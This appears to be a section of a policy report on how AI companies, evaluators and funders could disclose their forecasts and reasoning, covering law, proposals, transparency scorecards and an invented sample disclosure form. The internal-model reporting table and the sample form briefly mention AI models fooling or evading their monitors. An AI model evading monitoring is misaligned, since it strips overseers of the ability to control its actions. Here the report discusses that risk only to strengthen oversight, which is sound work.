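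Listed companies must also follow Regulation FD, which bars them from giving material information to selected investors without making it public. If an executive privately told a fund manager that AI would automate the company's research next year, the company might have to announce it. The rule allows disclosure to someone who has agreed to keep the information confidential, so a company could still show its records to an evaluator who agreed to this.

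Securities law protects investors, so a company's belief can matter a great deal to the public without being legally material. The law also imposes few disclosure duties on companies that stay private.

### Employees who speak out

Employees can reveal beliefs that a company won't publish, but their contracts may forbid it. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and risking the loss of shares they had already earned. Outsiders who heard no complaints from former staff therefore couldn't tell whether they were satisfied or afraid of losing their shares. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the agreements.

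SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's disclosure rules. Large companies must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group of employees covered. A researcher who works only on pretraining and sees an alarming result would probably not be protected.

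Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who tells the authorities about a suspected violation of the law. New York's RAISE Act has no section on employees, but the state's labour law protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Under federal rules, companies may not stop anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the regulator, and employees gain further protection once their company is listed.

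These laws mainly protect people who report wrongdoing or danger to officials or within the company. They would rarely help an engineer who told a journalist that the company privately expected AI to automate its research in 2027. Holding that belief isn't illegal, and the company could argue that the forecast was a trade secret.

### When rivals exchange information

Competition law can make it risky for companies to share plans privately with rivals. If rivals tell each other their future prices or output, they can stop competing without signing an agreement. American courts usually weigh the benefits of an exchange against its harm to competition, and are most suspicious when companies in an industry with few competitors share recent, detailed information about future plans. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google told each other their planned release dates or spending on computing power, the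 exchange would fit this description well.

American guidance for health care, which companies in other industries also used, described a safer way to share data. An independent party would collect data at least three months old from five or more companies, and no company could account for more than a quarter of any published figure. The government withdrew the guidance in 2023. It would have suited frontier AI badly anyway, because there are few leading companies and figures three months old would already be out of date.

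Publishing information is usually legally safer than sharing it with rivals in private meetings, because customers can use it too. This is an argument for posts like Pachocki's and Kaplan's. But a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same might look like an invitation to make an illegal agreement.

An agreement to slow down is legally riskier than an exchange of data, because it directly limits what companies produce. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because competition would make buildings less safe. AI companies could argue that they were agreeing on safety standards rather than suppressing competition, but they couldn't be confident of winning. They have more freedom to lobby together for a law that slows all of them down.

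### Which beliefs the rules reach

| | Closest legal requirement | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | The EU code's justification for accepting a model's risks | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
| **Strategic bets** | A description of the business and its main risks in an S-1 | Everyone |
| **Forecasts** | The EU code's estimates of when models will reach the next risk tier | The AI Office |
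| **Updates** | California's required justification for changing a safety framework | Everyone |

Disclosure law covers strategic bets least well. In an S-1, a company has to explain how it expects to make money and what might prevent that, but not why building AI at its present speed is wise for anyone else. No rule requires a company to say what evidence would make it stop building AI.

The rules on updates cover changes to documents more than changes in belief. Under SB 53, the imaginary company that cut its forecast from 60% to 40% wouldn't have to tell anyone, provided its safety framework stayed the same. If it were listed, it might have to tell investors, but only if the change made an earlier statement misleading or affected a trend it had to discuss. The EU code might require it to give the AI Office a new estimate if the change affected when it expected to reach a risk tier.

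Almost none of these rules apply to evaluators, research groups and funders, because they don't train frontier models or sell shares. American charities have to publish tax returns that list their larger grants, but the returns don't include a funder's reasons for choosing one programme over another or its estimate of when powerful AI will arrive.

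## What norms and institutions would make disclosure regular and useful?

Several proposed disclosure rules go further than existing law. They differ in what companies would reveal, to whom and how soon, and most concern AI models more than the beliefs of the people who build them.

### Four measures from 2024

In October 2024, soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in TIME. They had disagreed about the bill, but both thought the public couldn't debate AI policy properly without knowing what companies were building.

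One proposal is for a company to tell the public when it first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan. The company would reveal only that the capability exists, not how it was achieved. The government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. This would help planners most, because they would no longer have to wait for a release to learn about the capability. The main drawback is that rivals learn what is possible. Anonymity helps only a little, since in a field of three companies each rival would know that the announcement was about one of the other two. A company could also avoid announcing anything by setting a high threshold in its safety plan.

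Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, so that users could tell intended behaviour from mistakes. This takes little effort, and Anthropic and OpenAI already do it, but a model may not behave as the company describes.

Each company would publish its safety case, the argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe. The company could redact trade secrets and wouldn't need a regulator to approve the argument. Outside scientists could then look for errors, although heavy redaction would leave them little to examine.

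Ball and Kokotajlo wanted legal protection for employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks, and suggested starting from the wording in SB 1047. Such protection helps only if staff know about a problem and are willing to risk their careers.

### The case against building AGI in secret

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer while using it to build stronger systems. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would decide which of their warnings to act on.

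He explained why he no longer believed that openness would make the race worse. He now thought rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever anyone announced. His earlier view of openness had also been too simple, because a company can reveal what its models can do without releasing them. He had also underestimated how tempting it would be for even well-meaning leaders to abuse their power. He compared AGI to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

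Kokotajlo wanted chief executives to promise publicly that they wouldn't train AGI in secret. Once a model reached an agreed benchmark score, its developer would publish its best internal results. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model in internal use. The developer would keep a public safety case up to date, and employees could criticise it online without asking permission. He thought these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety arguments, and accepted that bad actors would learn some things sooner.

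The claim about rivals is the weakest part of his argument. In 2026 OpenAI paused some training and Anthropic delayed some, so both could have gone faster, and alarming news about a rival could still make them speed up. Access for 10,000 people is also hard to police. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of seriously misusing it in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. A company could also put off the benchmark that triggers its duties.

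### A reporting form for internal models

Charnock and colleagues worked out in more detail what companies should report about models they use internally for sensitive work such as AI research. They sorted their questions into four categories:

| Category | Example of what a company would report | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking | Outsiders can see a jump before release | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
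| Usage | What share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how far a faulty model's mistakes might spread | The company reveals how it works and may attract criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Whether it has tested if a model can fool its monitors | Outside experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn what to evade |
| Governance | Which uses it prohibits and who has access | Outsiders can see who controls powerful models | Companies may use a rival's weaker rules to excuse their own |

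Companies would give the public a summary and share sensitive details with regulators or trusted evaluators. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns against relying too much on private disclosure, because it can't create the trust and accountability that public disclosure does.

Charnock and colleagues proposed that a company issue a new report whenever its use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The first condition matters because Anthropic had three notable internal models between August and November 2026, so a purely quarterly report could have described an outdated one. But each company would decide which changes were significant.

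They didn't estimate how much staff time the system would take, but expected most of it to go into setup. They also acknowledged that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, and that a company might avoid investigating its own practices if it had to publish what it found.

Most of the questions are about the present. Companies would say how they plan to respond if a model behaves worryingly, which is useful, but they could complete the form without saying when they expect AI to automate their research.

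### Opening the research itself

The AI Futures Project's 2026 plan for fully open research depends on an agreement between the United States and China. Under the plan, companies would do their research in special data centres, and the public could see nearly all of it almost immediately, including the models' written reasoning. Anyone could buy computing time there to run their own experiments.

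The models' weights (the numbers learned in training) and some training data would stay secret. To make theft harder, the data centres would send out only about one megabyte per second. At that speed, a model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, would take 23 days to copy, even if the thief had the whole connection.

The group also considered having auditors in the data centres publish redacted reports, or preventing researchers from leaving with what they knew. It guessed very roughly that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under full openness, 47% with redacted reports and 14% under the strictest option. It still preferred full openness because it worried more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if they had to share them.

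The group expected leading companies and much of the US government to dislike the plan. It also worried that companies would avoid safety research that might embarrass them, because they couldn't hide the results. Without an international agreement, a company that adopted the plan alone would just give its methods to its rivals.

Cotra likes the plan for full openness partly because evaluators such as METR would no longer have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. But a record of every experiment wouldn't show what a company's leaders expected to happen or why they thought their strategy was wise, so people would have to ask for that separately.

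### How outsiders score openness now

Three scorecards compare what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on how much they reveal about building and selling their models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded companies' safety practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated companies' written safety policies for the nonprofit SaferAI, which has since updated its ratings.

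| | Transparency Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI ratings, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 13 companies, 100 indicators | 9 companies, 37 indicators | 12 companies, 65 weighted criteria |
| Highest | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Anthropic, C+ | Anthropic, 34% |
| Middle | Average of 41 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, C; Meta, D+; Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, D− | Median of 18% |
| Lowest | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, F | Cohere, 8% |
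| Closest to scoring forecasts | A roadmap for future models or products | A strategy for extreme risks | Probabilities for risk scenarios |
| Closest to scoring updates | A list of changes to the model | None | Criticism of unexplained changes to policies |

None of these assessments gives a company credit for publishing dated forecasts and later reporting how they turned out. A company could get full marks for its roadmap by announcing its next product. Stelling and colleagues looked for published probabilities of the harms that companies say they are preventing, and found none.

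The Transparency Index average fell from 58 to 41 in a year, but its researchers had made several indicators stricter, so companies didn't necessarily become that much more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports clearer evidence of declining cooperation, with 30% of the companies contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

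The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−. In the previous edition (2025), they got an A−, a B and a C respectively. But one of the ten indicators in this category is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe. The institute organised that call, so the grade partly measures agreement with its views. The institute also acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company with a poor strategy from one that has disclosed its strategy poorly.

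Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. A planner would want to know what, if anything, those companies had learned that justified the change. Stelling and colleagues found the same problem in safety policies. xAI's draft policy set specific capability thresholds, and its model Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking. The final policy, published in August 2025, omitted the thresholds. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether xAI had found a better approach or had removed a limit its model had already exceeded.

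Anthropic has proposed that companies keep old versions of their safety policies for at least five years, which would make changes to those policies easier to trace. Groups that publish scorecards could add pressure by checking whether each company has published numerical forecasts with dates, scored the ones that have come due and explained its major changes of plan. This would take little work, because they would only need to see whether the company had published each item.

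### Places to put forecasts

A public register would stop organisations from quietly editing or forgetting their predictions. An independent body would record each forecast with its date, probability and test, and later publish the result. There is some evidence from medicine that this can work. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 57% of large American heart and lung trials published before 2000 found a benefit, compared with 8% of later ones. Researchers running the later trials had to register in advance what they would measure, so they couldn't choose the most favourable result afterwards. Other changes in medicine may explain some of the difference.

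A register for AI would be cheap to run, but companies might not use it, even if the law required them to. A 2020 study found that only about 41% of American clinical trials that were legally required to report results had done so on time.

Expert panels can provide forecasts even when companies refuse to. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same group of experts repeatedly, so readers can see how their views change. But panels of outsiders have badly underestimated AI progress, partly because they lack the companies' information. A company could show confidential evidence to a panel and let its members publish only their probabilities. This would require the company to trust that members won't leak the evidence and readers to trust that the company hasn't cherry-picked it.

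In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, £1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 60p, traders collectively put the chance at about 60%. Prices change within minutes of news, but they are less reliable for distant events, because money tied up in a contract can't earn interest. At 5% interest, a contract on something 90% likely to happen in four years is worth only 74p today. Nobody could collect on a bet that AI will destroy civilisation. Employees of AI companies could also profit by trading on secrets, or by delaying a release they had bet against.

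A company could avoid some of these problems by running a market for its own staff and publishing the price. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a third company, and found that the markets' forecasts had up to a quarter less squared error than those of the companies' own experts. The price would reveal what staff expected without revealing anyone's evidence. But employees might trade less honestly if they knew investors were watching.

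Central banks offer a model for regular statements. Four times a year, the US Federal Reserve publishes each senior official's interest rate forecast, without names. An AI company whose leaders disagree about when AI will automate research could publish their forecasts in the same way, without first agreeing on one official date. New Zealand's central bank has published forecasts of its own interest rates since 1997, which shows that an institution can predict its own decisions without promising to make them.

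The public doesn't always notice that distinction. In 2021 the Reserve Bank of Australia said it didn't expect to raise interest rates until 2024 at the earliest. It raised them in May 2022, and its governor later apologised to people who had borrowed because of what the bank said. The bank had emphasised one expected date and said too little about what would change it. An AI company that publishes a single date for AGI could mislead people in the same way.

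Central banks also let outsiders examine their mistakes. After underestimating inflation, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. It published his criticisms in 2024. But central banks have no competitors, and governments require them to explain themselves. AI companies would need a law, or pressure from investors and staff, to keep publishing when the news was bad.

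### Evaluators, nonprofits and funders

Organisations that ask AI companies to be open should publish their own reasoning too. Most have fewer trade secrets to protect, so they have less excuse for not publishing it.

Evaluators could publish a list of the studies they proposed, the requests companies refused and the reports companies blocked. They could also forecast their own results before starting a study, so that readers could see which results surprised them. Companies might be less willing to work with evaluators who do this. An evaluator could reduce that risk by telling every company about the policy before work begins, and by reporting the number of refusals without naming the companies.

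Research groups can publish mistakes more easily. MIRI admitted that its favourite secret research had largely failed, and the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions. Kokotajlo's essay on secrecy is another good example, because he stated his old view and explained what was wrong with it. But he said the draft had sat unpublished for a year, during which anyone relying on his earlier view of openness didn't know he had abandoned it.

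GiveWell, which recommends charities, keeps a public page of its mistakes, including that its founders promoted it on internet forums in 2007 without saying who they were. GiveWell also publishes its calculations. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, another charity evaluator, used them to show that GiveWell hadn't properly considered whether the benefits of treating children for worms fade over time. GiveWell agreed, gave its critics a prize and then ran a contest for more criticism. The critics couldn't have found the mistake if GiveWell had published only its recommendations.

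Funders of AI work have disclosed some of their bets. In 2017 Open Philanthropy explained that it was giving OpenAI $30 million mainly to gain influence over the lab's approach to safety, partly through a board seat. It also disclosed personal ties between its executive director and people at OpenAI. Such explanations let outsiders judge a bet years later, but funders should also publish their own verdicts. Open Philanthropy has also tested its judgement by having staff make forecasts about their grants, and in 2022 it published an analysis of how hundreds of those forecasts had turned out.

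Disclosing views is particularly risky for funders, because applicants want their money. If a large funder announced a 70% chance of AGI by 2029, researchers who privately disagreed might still design projects around that date, and the funder would then see its own opinion repeated in the applications it received. It could reduce this risk by publishing the range of its staff's views and setting aside some money for people who disagree.

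### A model disclosure entry

An organisation could publish its most important beliefs on a standard one-page form. This example is for an invented company, Tamsin Labs:

| | Entry of 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Belief** | By the end of 2027, our AI will be able to do most week-long research tasks without help. |
| **Test** | By 31 December 2027, one of our models completes at least 50 of 100 tasks that each took a researcher about a week. An outside evaluator keeps the tasks secret and marks the answers. |
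| **Probability** | 55%. Our eight senior researchers gave figures from 30% to 80%. In September we said 35%. |
| **Evidence for** | Our best model completed 24 tasks in November, up from 9 in May. In September we had expected about 15. |
| **Evidence against** | It completed only 2 of the 30 tasks that involve choosing which experiment to run. |
| **What would change our mind** | We will repeat the test in March. If the model completes fewer than 30 tasks (35% likely), we will lower our estimate to about 35%. If it completes 30 to 39 (30% likely), we will stay at 55%. If it completes 40 or more (35% likely), we will go up to about 75%. |
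| **What we are doing about it** | We are moving 20 engineers from products to monitoring AI agents. We would move half of them back if our estimate fell below 30%. |
| **Commitment** | We will stop using AI agents to train new models if they evade our monitors in more than 1 in 100 staged attempts. |
| **What we are withholding** | The training method behind the recent improvement, because rivals could copy it. The evaluator has seen it and would put the probability at 50%. |
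| **Next entry** | 1 April 2027, or within 14 days if our estimate moves by 10 points. |

Readers can check whether the company's numbers make sense together. Its possible estimates in March, weighted by their chances, should average out to today's estimate:

0.35 × 35% + 0.30 × 55% + 0.35 × 75% = 55%

If they had averaged 65%, the company would be expecting the evidence to raise its estimate, and should have raised it already.

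The entry separates the commitment from the forecast, as AI Lab Watch recommends, so Tamsin could be wrong about 2027 without breaking a promise. The evaluator's own estimate helps readers judge how much the secret evidence matters. Rivals would still learn how well Tamsin's model performs, so a company that feared setting off a race could give the exact scores only to the evaluator and publish the rest.

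Writing the page might take senior staff a few days each quarter, and the evaluator's tests would probably cost more. Companies could most easily abuse the form by choosing harmless beliefs. To prevent this, outsiders could set a few questions that every frontier company has to answer, such as when it expects AI to do most of its research and what would make it stop. This would also make companies easier to compare.

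A funder could use the same form with a different test. It might predict how many of the researchers it trains will still be working on AI safety in three years, and say what result would make it fund something else.

### Would required openness become box-ticking?

A reader commented on Transformer's article that "we need transparency" was becoming a mantra, and asked for mechanisms that would work. Many disclosure rules produce documents that nobody learns much from. Under Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015, large companies must publish a yearly statement on what they are doing about forced labour, but they can comply by stating that they have done nothing. Charnock and colleagues worry that companies will treat their list of questions as the most they should disclose rather than the least.

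Even simple disclosures may help less than they first appear to. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by about 20%. But in 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues showed that a salmonella outbreak just before grading began had distorted the comparison, and they found no convincing evidence that the grades had helped.

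Required openness can also change how people talk in private. In 1993 the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that less experienced officials then came better prepared but took less part in back-and-forth debate. On balance, the researchers thought the officials' contributions became more informative. An AI company would have more to fear from lawsuits than the Federal Reserve does, so its staff might become more guarded. That risk is a good reason to publish a company's conclusions and main evidence rather than records of its meetings.

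The box-ticking objection is strongest against rules that require descriptions, because lawyers can write one that is true of almost any company. Numerical forecasts are harder to turn into boilerplate. Readers would soon notice if a company answered 50% to every question. A forecast also becomes more informative once its date has passed and readers can check it against the outcome, whereas few people reread an old policy statement.

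Lawmakers could require frontier companies to answer a few numerical questions each quarter and leave explanations voluntary, though readers might not believe a number given without reasons. The law can't force companies to reason well, and a legal duty to explain every belief would probably produce long, cautious documents.
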